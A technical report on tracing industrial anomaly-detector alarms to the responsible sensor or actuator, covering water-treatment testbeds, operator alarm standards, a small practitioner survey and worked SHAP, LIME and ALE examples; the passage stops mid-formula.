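# Explaining industrial sensor alarms so that operators can act: tracing an anomaly to the sensor or actuator responsible

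## From plant sensors to an alarm

Industrial anomaly detection is the automatic search for abnormal behaviour in the data that a factory, water works or engine produces while running. The data come from sensors, which measure the process, and from actuators such as valves, pumps, motors and switches, which change it. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses the name Industrial Internet of Things (industrial IoT) for networked sensors, instruments and machines that use internet connections to improve an industrial process. An anomaly detector is a model that scores how far the current data depart from normal operation and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

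Most detectors flag the plant as abnormal and leave the operator to find out which of its dozens or hundreds of devices is responsible. Researchers have tried to identify the device with attribution methods, which divide a model's output among its inputs. The main ones in this report are SHAP, LIME and ALE. Researchers hope that alarms will come with the name of a sensor or valve that somebody can inspect, isolate or repair. How well this works depends partly on what goes into the alarm, and the identity of a device can get lost at several steps between the pipework and the alarm.

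### A tank, a valve and a pump

In the first stage of a small water treatment plant in Singapore, raw water enters a tank through a motorised valve (MV-101), and a flow meter (FIT-101) measures the inflow. A level sensor (LIT-101) measures the water's height, and a pump (P-101) moves the water on to the second stage. *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment* (Goh, Adepu and colleagues, 2017) lists every device in the plant. It defines a sensor as a device that converts a physical parameter into an electronic value, and an actuator as one that converts a signal into a physical output, such as a pump switching on.

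A control loop connects sensors and actuators. The level sensor sends its reading to a controller, usually a small industrial computer. The controller compares the reading with a set point, the target that an operator has entered, and sends commands to the valve and the pump. The water level changes, the sensor measures the change, and the cycle starts again. According to NIST, one cycle can take from milliseconds to minutes.

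Because of the loop, trouble in one device soon appears in others. In one experiment, Goh and colleagues replaced the reading of LIT-301, the level sensor on a tank in the third stage, with a false value of 1,100 mm for seven minutes. The controller responded as if there were too much water and ran the pump to the fourth stage, while the real level fell below its low mark. Given enough time, the tank would have run dry, damaging the pumps. The pump was working properly during the experiment, so an engineer who inspected it would have found nothing to repair.

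### From readings to a score

A logging server in the Singapore plant stores one value per device per second. Each device's stream of values is a channel, and with $N$ channels the state of the plant at second $t$ is a list of $N$ numbers, $x_t$. The channels have different units, so engineers usually rescale them first. Koistinen, Hellsten and colleagues (2026), in *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network*, use the lowest and highest values in the training data:

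$$x' = \frac{x - x_{\min}}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}}$$

They treat a control state such as on, off or auto differently, with one yes-or-no input for each possible state.

One second of data is weak evidence of whether a plant is behaving normally, because the same reading can be normal or abnormal depending on what came before it. A rising tank level, for example, is normal while the inlet valve is open but abnormal some time after it has closed. Detectors therefore work on a time window, a block of consecutive readings that slides forward through the record. *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection* (Fung, Zeng and Bauer, 2024), which compares attribution methods on industrial control systems (ICS), uses the previous 50 readings of every channel, or 2,550 numbers per window for a plant with 51 channels.

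These numbers can go into the model as they are, or engineers can first condense them into statistics. Each numerical input to the model is called a feature. *Neuro-symbolic AI for Predictive Maintenance (PdM)* (Hamilton and Ali, 2026), a review of the maintenance literature, gives two common statistics, the root mean square and the kurtosis. The root mean square of a window of $T$ readings, $\sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_t x_t^2}$, grows with the overall strength of a vibration. Kurtosis grows when the signal contains rare, sharp spikes. *ShaTS* (Franco de la Peña, Perales Gómez and Fernández Maimó, 2025) describes a detector for rotating machinery that computes such statistics for each sensor over a 100-second window. One physical sensor then supplies several features, so an explanation in terms of features is no longer automatically one in terms of devices.

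The model's task is to predict what the readings should be. A forecasting network takes the window of the last $h$ states and predicts the next one:

$$\hat{x}_t = f(x_{t-h}, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

An autoencoder compresses the window into a smaller set of numbers and tries to rebuild the original readings from them. Both learn from normal operation only, so both should do well on normal data and badly on anything else. The detector then squares the error on each channel $j$ and takes the average, the mean squared error (MSE):

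$$s_j = (x_j - \hat{x}_j)^2, \qquad \text{MSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} s_j$$

Suppose that somebody feeds a falsely low level into the first tank's controller, which opens the valve and stops the pump. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means an open valve or a running pump, the figures for one second might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Channel | Predicted | Observed | Squared error |
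|---|---|---|---|
| Level sensor LIT-101 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.0484 |
| Flow meter FIT-101 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.0025 |
| Inlet valve MV-101 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.0025 |
| Pump P-101 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.0100 |

The four errors add up to 0.0634, so their average is 0.0159, which is above the threshold of 0.0100 and sets off the alarm. In a plant of 51 channels, with the other 47 predicted perfectly, the same four errors would average only 0.0012. The threshold would also be lower, because it comes from the same kind of average. But real channels are never perfectly predictable, and the ordinary errors of the other fifty can mask a modest false reading on one device.

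Setting the threshold requires no examples of faults. Fung and colleagues hold back a fifth of the normal data, run the trained network on it and use the 99.95th percentile of the resulting scores as the threshold. At one reading per second, scores would still exceed it for about 43 seconds of a normal day. Koistinen and colleagues watch for sudden jumps in the score instead of its level, and set their limit so that one normal window in a thousand exceeds it. With a window every ten seconds, they expect a false alarm about once every three hours. A stricter threshold gives operators fewer false alarms, but more faults are missed or detected late.

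### Kinds of detector, and why failures are scarce

Detectors that learn without labelled faults are usually called unsupervised. Besides autoencoders and forecasting networks, they include isolation forests, ECOD and DeepSVDD. An isolation forest cuts the data at random values of random features and counts the cuts needed to separate a point from the rest; outliers need fewer. ECOD (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) estimates how far out in the tail of each feature's observed distribution a value lies, then combines these tail probabilities into one score. DeepSVDD trains a neural network $\phi$ to map normal windows close to a central point $c$, then scores a new window $x$ by the squared distance between $\phi(x)$ and $c$, $\lVert \phi(x) - c \rVert^2$.

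The choice of detector affects how easily operators can trace an alarm to a sensor or actuator. A forecasting network or an autoencoder computes an error for each channel before averaging the errors, and ECOD computes a tail probability for each feature. DeepSVDD mixes all the channels in its network before computing a single distance, so it has no separate score for each channel.

A supervised classifier learns from labelled examples of each fault and outputs a fault type, such as "sticking valve", which is closer to what a repair crew wants. But someone has to define the faults in advance and supply the examples, and Fung and colleagues consider this infeasible for attacks on large, complex plants.

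Examples of failure are scarce because, as Hamilton and Ali point out, companies typically repair equipment before it fails catastrophically. Even when something goes wrong, the cause may stay uncertain. Goh and colleagues argue that real industrial plants cannot supply accurate datasets because faults or attacks there "can only be assumed at best".

*Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) argues that a plant can collect a small number of labelled failures from its maintenance archive with almost no extra work, because engineers already investigate shutdowns and log component replacements. The paper's examples have 12 to 21 labelled failures each. A handful of labelled time intervals may be enough to improve a detection model. These records are less helpful for tracing an alarm to a device, because a replacement order records which part the crew changed,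 which may not be the part that started the trouble.

### Three test plants

To check whether an attribution is right, researchers need anomalies whose origin they already know. Most of the evidence on process plants comes from three sources, two physical and one simulated.

The Singapore plant is the Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT), a small working plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design (SUTD) that produces five gallons of filtered water a minute. Its six stages store raw water, dose it with chemicals, filter it through fine membranes, remove chlorine with ultraviolet light, push it through reverse osmosis and store the result. The 51 channels include backup pumps and one pump that did not yet exist when Goh and colleagues compiled their list. They ran the plant continuously for eleven days, seven of them normal and four with attacks, most of which targeted a single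 device. The normal week began with empty tanks, and the plant took about five hours to settle, so a detector trained on the full week also learns from start-up data.

The number of attacks varies by source. Goh and colleagues report 36, SUTD's *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)* page lists 41, and Fung and colleagues use 32, which they split into 43 manipulations of single devices. Success rates from different papers on SWaT therefore do not always have the same denominator.

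Water Distribution (WADI), the sister plant, can take treated water from SWaT and pass it through elevated reservoirs to six consumer tanks, according to SUTD's *Water Distribution (WaDi)* page. It is larger than SWaT, with 123 sensors and actuators. The original dataset covers 14 normal days and two days with 15 attacks in total. SUTD later removed readings from periods when the plant was unstable.

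The Tennessee Eastman process is a software simulation in which a reactor, a condenser, a separator, a compressor and a stripper turn gases into two liquid products. Downs and Vogel (1993) published it in *A plant-wide industrial process control problem* as a test case for control engineers, with 12 valves and 41 measurements. They based it on a real process, according to *Revision of the Tennessee Eastman Process Model* (Bathelt, Ricker and Jelali, 2015). *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning* (Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues, 2026) uses a version with 52 variables and 20 fault types, with 500 simulated runs of each fault. Seven faults are sudden steps in a feed or a temperature, five are random variations, one is a slow drift in the reaction and two are sticking valves. The original description doesn't explain the other five, so they can't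 be used to check an attribution, although Bathelt and colleagues identify three of them in their revised simulator as disturbances in steam supply and heat transfer.

A simulator can produce as many faults as needed. *Extended Tennessee Eastman Reference Data* (Reinartz and colleagues, 2021) covers 28 faults in six operating modes. But according to *Supporting Information for: Beyond Tennessee Eastman* (2026), such simulators lack the noise and irregular faults of real plants.

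### Staged attacks and ordinary wear

SWaT and WADI are valuable for attribution because the researchers caused the anomalies themselves. For each attack on SWaT, Goh and colleagues logged the start, the end, the device, the false value and the intended effect. This log is the ground truth for checking an attribution method. If the attacker changed LIT-101, a good method ranks LIT-101 at or near the top of its list. Fung and colleagues applied the same idea to the Tennessee Eastman simulator. They manipulated sensors and actuators one at a time, by two to five standard deviations, and obtained 89 usable anomalies.

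Wear, such as a fouling membrane or a drifting sensor, has no clear starting point and does not reverse by itself. An attack, by contrast, begins at a known second, often with an abrupt jump, and the device works as before when it ends. Slow faults can also go undetected for a long time. Ammar Khodja and colleagues explain that a model trained on all of a plant's operating conditions at once has to treat a wide range of readings as normal, so it detects sensor drift only after the deviation has grown well past the point where early intervention was possible.

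In a staged attack, the device responsible is always one of the recorded channels, but a real fault may lie in a part that no channel measures. If the impeller inside P-101 wears down, the pump's own channel still reads "on", as predicted, and the errors appear in the flow and the tank level. A method that traces every staged attack correctly could miss this fault entirely. Datasets also don't always label real faults. During a run of both Singapore plants in December 2023, staff held the flow to one WADI consumer tank at zero to avoid triggering a faulty sensor, and SUTD lists the resulting dataset as clean.

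### One number for the whole plant

Maintenance engineers separate detection from diagnosis. *TARD* (2025), a paper on fault detection under changing operating conditions, defines detection as identifying abnormal behaviour, and diagnosis as isolating the fault, determining its root cause and classifying it. The score in the tank example achieves only detection. Swapping the errors of the level sensor and the pump in the table leaves the mean squared error at 0.0159, so the alarm is identical even though the pattern of errors is different. Fung and colleagues found that most proposed machine-learning detectors for industrial control identify only whether the system as a whole is normal or anomalous. That leaves the operator with 51 channels in six stages to consider in SWaT, and 123 channels in WADI.

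## What an operator needs to know when an alarm sounds

Control-room operators handled alarms long before anyone applied machine learning to sensor data, and the process industries have standards for how alarms should work. The International Society of Automation (ISA) published ISA-18.2 in 2009 and updated it in 2016. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) adopted it as IEC 62682, whose second edition is *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022).

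ISA-18.2, as quoted in Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021), defines an alarm as an audible or visible signal that alerts the operator to an equipment malfunction, a process deviation or an abnormal condition "requiring a timely response". *Alarm Management*, a guide from the safety consultancy exida, explains that this excludes messages for engineers, maintenance technicians or managers, as well as notices of normal conditions, such as a pump that has stopped as planned.

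By this definition, much of anomaly detectors' output is not yet an alarm. *Why is alarm management an issue?*, from the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), recommends that every alarm have a defined response and that operators have enough time to carry it out before the situation escalates. A conventional alarm monitors a single variable, so engineers can define the response in advance. For example, they can decide that the operator should close the inlet valve when the level in a tank is too high. A detector's alarm covers all 51 channels of the Singapore water plant (SWaT) at once, so nobody can write a single response for it beforehand.

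Conventional alarms can also leave operators short of information, because an alarm's tag, description and set point may not be enough to guide the response (Alford et al., 2019, *Applying Alarm Management*). Engineers have often already worked out the right guidance while reviewing the alarm, so one remedy is to link that guidance to the alarm. Device-level attribution, which gives each physical sensor or actuator a share of the anomaly score, could help in the same way. If the attribution identifies a valve, the control system can display the procedure for that valve.

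Time limits how much explanation an operator can use. Suppose the level in a tank is rising by 5 mm a minute and the alarm sounds 100 mm below the rim. The operator then has 20 minutes to notice the alarm, work out what is wrong and stop the inflow. Other alarms may be sounding too. An alarm flood is a rate of alarms too high for an operator to manage effectively. The OPC Foundation, which publishes a standard for exchanging industrial data, gives the example of more than ten alarms in ten minutes, which leaves the operator less than a minute for each.

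Finding a broken part can easily take longer than 20 minutes, so the operator first has to keep the tank from overflowing, perhaps by closing a valve by hand. A maintenance crew looks for the fault afterwards. The same alarm starts both jobs, but they require different information.

### From the alarm to the repair

IEC 62682 divides the operator's part into three steps: detect, diagnose and respond. Stanton's *Alarm Information in Fault Diagnosis* used interviews, questionnaires and observation to identify six stages: observe, accept, analyse, investigate, correct and monitor. An anomaly score alone helps only at the start of either sequence. *Managing the unexpected* (2025), a study of control-room operators, reports that recovery from safety alarms is typically not automated because the potential causes vary so widely, so people do most of the remaining work.

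An operator needs to know where the fault is, its likely cause, how urgent it is and what to check next. The location narrows the search from a plant to a device. The cause matters because an alarm usually reports an effect. For example, Stanton describes an alarm that reads "Oxygen in flue high/low", which leaves out the cause and covers two conditions that require different recovery strategies. Urgency determines whether to stop the plant now or wait for the next planned shutdown. The next check should be quick and could confirm the suspected fault or rule it out.

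Attribution mainly addresses the first of these needs. It may give a clue to the cause, but it doesn't show how long the plant can keep running or provide a test procedure. Someone who knows the plant has to add those.

An explanation is actionable if it identifies something the operator can inspect, isolate, repair or replace. "Valve MV-101 is probably stuck" meets this test, but "Input 212 raised the score by 0.3" does not unless somebody can match input 212 to a piece of equipment. An actionable explanation that is wrong can do more harm than a vague one, because a crew may take apart a working valve.

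### Three faults behind one reading

Suppose that the level sensor on SWaT's first tank, LIT-101, reads far lower than the detector predicted, and the attribution method puts LIT-101 at the top of its list. At least three kinds of fault could be responsible, and each requires different work:

| What has failed | What is happening in the tank | Quick check | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sensor misreads | The water is higher than the reading | Measure the level by another means | Recalibrate or replace LIT-101 |
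| An actuator sticks | The level is low because valve MV-101 has not opened fully | Compare the valve's real position with its command | Free or replace MV-101 |
| The equipment fails | The level is low because the tank leaks | Look for escaping water | Seal the tank |

The top-ranked device is the faulty one only when a misreading sensor caused the alarm. If a valve is stuck, the list points to the right part of the plant but the wrong device. If there is a leak, every sensor and actuator is working properly, so replacing the level sensor would waste money without fixing the leak.

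The immediate response also differs. If the sensor is wrong, the controller is filling the tank based on a false reading, and the operator should probably take over by hand. If the tank is leaking, the low reading is correct, and an operator who dismisses it as a sensor fault makes things worse.

Even a correct device name may not tell the operator whom to call, because the cause could be a deliberate attack. An attacker who falsifies the reading of LIT-101 produces much the same data as a faulty sensor, but the device is fine and the work belongs to the security team. The University of Glasgow's *Data Driven Anomaly Detection and Explainability* warns that a system fault can have effects indistinguishable from those of a sophisticated attack. *Revisiting Anomaly Detection in ICS* (2020), which draws on interviews with 19 people, including engineers at steel and water plants, concludes that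 people respond very differently to an attack than to a fault. It also reports that most machine-learning detectors cannot tell the two apart.

### What practitioners find difficult

Research on industrial detectors has focused on raising alarms. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on industrial intrusion detection, calls work on what happens after an alert "critically underrepresented" and attributes this partly to plant operators' secrecy. It also notes that responding to an alert may mean interrupting the process, so a false alarm can be expensive.

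For *Adopting AI to Protect Industrial Control Systems*, Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2025) held 18 semi-structured interviews with people who work on protecting these systems, to find out how they deal with alarms and why AI-based detectors are still uncommon in practice. A poster by the same researchers, *Detecting, Explaining, and Managing Anomalies in Industrial Control Systems (ICS)*, lists engineers, vendors and consultants among the interviewees. It divides alarm work into three stages: setting up detection before an incident, diagnosing and responding to alarms during it, and improving the alarm system afterwards.

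The interviewees often struggled with tasks beyond detection, such as diagnosing alarms, so Fung and colleagues propose building AI tools for those tasks too. The interviews revealed other obstacles to adoption, such as limited data collection and low trust in vendors' technology. The researchers suggest interactive pilot projects in which practitioners can see how a model works.

These interviews are the best evidence that diagnosis is a problem for the people who deal with alarms. But the interviewees work on protecting industrial plants from attack. A mechanic who looks after pumps might describe the difficulties differently, and might already know which pump tends to fail.

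### A survey of seven people

For their 2024 comparison of attribution methods, Fung and colleagues also surveyed seven practitioners, recruited through emails and LinkedIn messages, about how accurate an attribution has to be. The question mattered because the top-ranked device was the manipulated one in fewer than 39% of attacks.

The participants read about a simulated attack on SWaT and saw a sample list of ten suspect devices, out of the 34 in a reduced version of the dataset. The list showed each device's current value, anomaly score and alert level. A pressure sensor, DPIT-301, came first with a score of 10.11, followed by a valve with 8.74 and a pump with 2.03. The other seven scores were between 0.45 and 0.54.

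The participants then rated hypothetical versions of this output from 1 ("not at all useful") to 5 ("extremely useful"). The versions differed in the number of devices on the list and in the error rate, meaning the share of attacks in which the manipulated device is missing from the list. The average ratings were as follows, with the error rates in brackets:

| Devices shown | High error rate | Medium error rate | Low error rate |
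|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.29 (70%) | 2.00 (40%) | 2.86 (20%) |
| 5 | 1.57 (50%) | 2.57 (30%) | 4.14 (10%) |
| 10 | 1.57 (40%) | 2.86 (20%) | 4.29 (5%) |
| 20 | 2.14 (30%) | 3.14 (10%) | 4.43 (5%) |
| All 34 | – | – | 2.43 (0%) |

A list of ten devices scored 4.29 if it omitted the responsible device 5% of the time, but 1.57 if it did so 40% of the time. The complete list always includes the responsible device but scored only 2.43, presumably because the operator still has to do most of the searching.

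The high ratings are for a level of accuracy that Fung and colleagues' methods did not reach. Their best combination of methods had roughly the medium error rates, which received ratings from 2.00 to 3.14. Raw-error ranking, which orders devices by how far each reading departs from the detector's prediction, had roughly the high error rates, which received ratings from 1.29 to 2.14. Fung and colleagues conclude that operators would find their best methods "moderately useful", but in the table this is true only of the list of 20.

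In their written answers, three participants complained about false alarms that send people on "wild goose chases", and two said that alerts come with too little data and context to trace the cause. Two would use attributions to choose follow-up tests and consult runbooks, which are written procedures for known problems. Two others would combine attributions with other sources, such as control-system logs. Two generally preferred more information, while a chief information security officer wanted less, because investigating too many false suspects would take too much effort.

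A study of seven people can show very little. If one person had given an answer one point higher or lower, the average would have changed by 0.14, which is the entire difference between the averages for ten devices (4.29) and twenty (4.43). Most of the seven worked in security. The only one with "operator" in the job title supervised ground control for unmanned vehicles, and nobody was listed as a maintenance technician.

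The design of the questions may have influenced the answers too. Participants rated a 10% error rate 4.14 for a list of five, where it was the lowest of the three options, but 3.14 for a list of twenty, where it was the middle one. Some of that gap may reflect a dislike of long lists, but participants may also have been comparing the three rates with each other instead of judging each on its own. They were also rating an imagined tool and didn't have to find a fault with it, so the results are better evidence of what they would like than of what would help them, which only trials with real tasks can measure.

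### In which order to inspect the suspects

One participant, a consultant, preferred a list of at most ten devices with few errors, but added that the right length depends on how much testing it takes to find the culprit. A simple calculation shows why testing effort matters. Suppose that a crew has three suspects, that exactly one of them is faulty, and that an inspection always reveals the fault. The numbers are invented:

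| Suspect | Probability of fault | Inspection time | Probability per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump P-101 | 0.5 | 60 minutes | 0.0083 |
| Level sensor LIT-101 | 0.3 | 10 minutes | 0.0300 |
| Valve MV-101 | 0.2 | 20 minutes | 0.0100 |

The crew always carries out the first inspection. It carries out the second only if the first finds nothing, and the third only if the first two find nothing. With probabilities $p_1, p_2, p_3$ and times $t_1, t_2, t_3$ in the order of inspection, the average time is

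$$t_1 + (1 - p_1)\,t_2 + (1 - p_1 - p_2)\,t_3$$

If the crew checks the most probable component first and works down, the order is pump, sensor, valve, and the average time is $60 + 0.5 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 20 = 69$ minutes. If it goes by probability per minute, the order is sensor, valve, pump, and the average is $10 + 0.7 \times 20 + 0.5 \times 60 = 54$ minutes, which is 15 minutes shorter.

The second rule always gives the lowest average under these assumptions. If two suspects, $i$ and $j$, are next to each other in the order, inspecting $i$ first saves the time $t_j$ whenever $i$ is at fault, or $p_i t_j$ on average. Inspecting $j$ first saves $p_j t_i$ on average. So $i$ should come first if $p_i t_j > p_j t_i$, which is the same as $p_i / t_i > p_j / t_j$. The rule also works with costs in place of times, including the cost of stopping the process for an inspection.

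Device-level attribution shortens the list of devices the crew has to check. If all 51 channels of SWaT were equally suspect and each took ten minutes to check, the crew would need 26 checks on average, or more than four hours. A short list saves time only if it includes the faulty device. If the fault lies in a fourth device, or in a part that no channel measures, the crew spends 90 minutes on the three suspects and finds nothing.

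An attribution score measures how much a device's readings contributed to the model's output, not how likely the device is to be the cause, so it can't be used as a probability in this calculation. A healthy device that reacts to a fault elsewhere can contribute as much as the faulty one. Dividing the scores by their total makes them add up to 1 but doesn't change what they measure. In the survey's sample list, DPIT-301 has 41% of the ten devices' total score, but that doesn't mean it has a 41% chance of being the cause.

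Scores can mislead even when they rank the devices correctly. Suppose the attribution method gives the pump 0.9 and the other two 0.05 each, while the real probabilities are still 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A crew that treats the scores as probabilities will inspect the pump first, then the sensor, then the valve, and the average goes back up to 69 minutes. To turn scores into probabilities, a plant would need a record of past alarms with confirmed causes, so that engineers could count how often a device with a given score was at fault. Failures are rare, so building this record takes a long time.

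### What national cyber agencies ask for

Without reliable probabilities, an operator has to check the model's output against something else. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and seven other national agencies published *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, which covers AI in systems that control physical processes. It recommends training staff to check AI output against other sources, such as vibration sensors, temperature sensors, voltage readings or their own senses, and to know what to do if the output is invalid. For the tank, a second measurement of the level would show whether the sensor is misreading or the level has changed because of a stuck valve or a leak.

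The agencies link poor explainability to longer recovery times, harder troubleshooting, reduced availability and danger to people. They also warn that erroneous alarms distract operators and can lead to further human error. In a fictional example about predicting failures in an industrial generator, they require erroneous alarms to be rare, provide context and remain actionable.

The agencies want operators to request clear documentation of how an AI system reaches its decisions, and to explore models or tools that make those decisions easier to understand. They do not ask for the system to name the device responsible, so an operator could receive thorough documentation of a model's reasoning and still not know which valve to inspect. They also note that explanation tools are meant to help AI developers understand a model, and call it an "open question" whether such tools would be adequate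 for operational technology.

### Which unit an operator can act on

Franco de la Peña and colleagues, who developed the attribution method ShaTS for industrial time series, define an actionable explanation more specifically, as one that traces the anomaly to the sensor or actuator involved. In 2025 they applied this criterion to eleven earlier systems and found that seven met it.

Three of the four that fell short use SHAP to attribute an alarm to individual features, such as the skewness of a signal, but do not add up the shares of all the features from one sensor. One monitors rotating machinery with isolation forests and a nearest-neighbour method. Another, FedeX, is a distributed detector built around an autoencoder, and the third diagnoses faults with a support vector machine classifier. The fourth, the Exathlon benchmark, applies LIME and another explanation method to several detectors,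 but Franco de la Peña and colleagues judge that its explanations do not support targeted interventions.

Five of the seven that passed add up the shares. One predicts the remaining useful life of turbofan engines (how long an engine can run before it needs an overhaul or fails) and sums each sensor's SHAP values over time. Another applies SHAP, LIME and ALE to the detectors ECOD and DeepSVDD. The other three use SHAP with recurrent networks, and one of these also uses convolutional networks and LIME. Of the remaining two, one compares each sensor's predicted and actual values, and the other groups the features by sensor before looking for causes.

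A system that fails the test can pass it just by summing the attributions for each sensor's features instead of reporting them separately, with no change to the detector or the attributions themselves. The test covers only the form of the answer, so a system that always named the wrong valve would pass. The sorting also isn't based on any trials with operators.

The criterion suits a water plant, where a technician can walk up to MV-101 and take it apart. It suits a motor less well, because a vibration sensor on the casing may pick up damage in a bearing that has no sensor of its own, and replacing the vibration sensor would not repair the bearing. An analyst might learn more from the separate features, since high kurtosis can indicate a damaged bearing, but summing the features loses that information. For such a machine, it is most useful to identify the part that wears out, and a system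 that Franco de la Peña and colleagues class as not actionable could help an expert find it.

The part an alarm explanation should identify depends on the equipment. An airline may need to know which section of an engine to overhaul, and a production line supervisor may need to know which station to stop. ShaTS can calculate attributions for individual devices, whole process stages or moments within the time window.

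## How SHAP, LIME and ALE assign an alarm to its inputs

SHAP, LIME and ALE all work from a detector's inputs and output, but they measure different things. An example with only two inputs shows how. Two gauges measure the level of the same tank, so they should agree, and the anomaly score is the square of the gap between them:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = (x_1 - x_2)^2$$

In an invented example, gauge 1 reads 4 and gauge 2 reads 1, which gives a score of 9 and sets off the alarm. The operator wants to know which gauge to replace.

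### SHAP

The Shapley value is a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the players who produced it. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, illustrate it with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. An employee's share is the average amount by which the profit rises when that person joins, taken over all possible groups of colleagues. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, apply the rule to models under the name SHAP, with the inputs as players and the model's output as the gain. The share of input $i$ is

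$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all inputs, $S$ is a group of inputs that leaves out $i$, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the inputs in $S$ have their real values. The fraction is the probability that the inputs in $S$, and no others, come before $i$ in a random order. The formula therefore gives the change in output when $i$ is switched to its real value, averaged over every possible order of switching the inputs one at a time.

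A detector can't run with a reading missing, so the other inputs need stand-in values, known as the baseline. With a baseline of 0 for both gauges, the detector produces four scores:

| Real readings used | Values given to the detector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Gauge 1 only | (4, 0) | 16 |
| Gauge 2 only | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Both | (4, 1) | 9 |

If gauge 1 comes first, it raises the score from 0 to 16, and gauge 2 then lowers it by 7. If gauge 2 comes first, it raises the score by 1, and gauge 1 adds 8. The averages are

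$$\phi_1 = \frac{16 + 8}{2} = 12, \qquad \phi_2 = \frac{1 - 7}{2} = -3$$

and they add up to the score of 9. Gauge 2 has a negative share because its reading of 1 is closer to gauge 1's reading than the baseline of 0 is. That doesn't mean gauge 2 is working.

The numbers come from multiplying out the square, which gives $x_1^2 + x_2^2 - 2x_1x_2$, or $16 + 1 - 8$. Each gauge gets its own square plus half of the joint term of $-8$.

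The case for the Shapley value rests on four axioms, which Franco de la Peña and colleagues set out for industrial data:

- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the whole amount, which here is the difference between the alarm's score and the baseline's score.
- **Symmetry:** two inputs that make the same difference to every group get the same share.
- **Dummy:** an input that never changes the output gets nothing.
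- **Additivity:** the shares for the sum of two models are the sums of the shares for each model.

Additivity is convenient for detectors that average the errors of many channels, because an engineer can attribute each channel's error separately and then average the attributions.

For a given definition of $v(S)$, the Shapley values are the only division that satisfies all four axioms. But the definition depends on how the missing inputs are filled in, and there are several ways to do this. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, compare several of these ways and find that they give very different results, "rendering the uniqueness result meaningless".

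The exact calculation would also take too long for a real plant. Two gauges require four scores, but 51 channels require $2^{51}$, or about 2.3 quadrillion. At a million scores per second, a computer would take 71 years, even with a single reading per channel instead of a window of 50.

The simplest approximation draws a limited number of random orders. In the gauge example, each order gives gauge 1 either 16 or 8, so an average over 100 random orders would typically miss the true value of 12 by about 0.4. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP uses a regression instead. It switches random groups of inputs to their real values, records the outputs, and fits a linear model in which a group of size $|S|$ out of $M$ inputs has the weight

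$$\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|S|}\,|S|\,(M-|S|)}$$

Groups with almost none or almost all of the inputs have the largest weights, and the fit must exactly match the outputs for no inputs and for all inputs. For the gauges, the best fit is again 12 and −3, which is 4 below the score for each gauge alone.

SHAP values can be computed faster for some kinds of model. Tree SHAP, for example, computes exact values for decision trees in a reasonable time. Chen and colleagues compare 24 algorithms and conclude that those written for one type of model are much faster, while those that work with any model are more flexible but depend on random sampling.

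### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) replaces the model near one data point with a simpler one that people can read. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe three steps. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the input and runs the model on each. It gives copies close to the original more weight. It then fits a simple model $g$, usually a linear one, by minimising

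$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z)\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

$D(x,z)$ is the distance between the original $x$ and the copy $z$, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. $\Omega$ penalizes complexity, and Ribeiro and colleagues use it to cap the number of inputs in the explanation. The coefficients of $g$ are the attributions.

For the gauges, four altered copies are enough. Moving each reading up or down by 0.1 gives these scores:

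| | Gauge 2 at 0.9 | Gauge 2 at 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gauge 1 at 4.1 | 10.24 | 9.00 |
| Gauge 1 at 3.9 | 9.00 | 7.84 |

All four copies are equally far from the original, so they have equal weight. The average score is 9.62 when gauge 1 reads 4.1 and 8.42 when it reads 3.9. The score rises by 1.20 over a distance of 0.2, so the slope is 6. The same calculation for gauge 2 gives −6.

These slopes are rates of change, so they don't add up to 9. They are also equal in size, so the software ranks gauge 1 first if it sorts by signed value and ties the two gauges if it sorts by absolute value.

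Ribeiro and colleagues apply LIME to text and images, where it switches words or image patches off instead of nudging them. For the gauges, this would mean setting a reading to 0. If the weight halves for each reading switched off, the coefficients become 10.7 and −4.3, so two reasonable versions of LIME give different coefficients for the same alarm. Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME's weights are a matter of judgement, and that only the weights in Kernel SHAP lead to the Shapley values.

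Ribeiro and colleagues also warn that if the model is highly non-linear even close to the data point, there may be no faithful linear explanation. Isolation forests can have this problem because their score depends on a count of cuts and changes in steps. A small change to a reading may leave the score the same, and LIME would then assign a slope of zero to an input that matters.

### ALE

ALE (accumulated local effects) describes how a model behaves over a whole dataset. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, introduced it as a way to plot the effect of one input at a time. The calculation for input $j$ goes as follows:

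1. Divide the observed range of the input into bins with about the same number of data rows in each.
2. For every row in a bin, run the model with input $j$ set to the bin's upper edge and then to its lower edge, leaving the other inputs alone, and take the difference.
3. Average the differences in each bin, and add up the averages from the lowest bin to the value of interest.
4. Shift the whole curve so that its average over the data is zero.

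With bin edges $z_0, z_1, \dots$ and $n_k$ rows in bin $k$, steps 2 and 3 give

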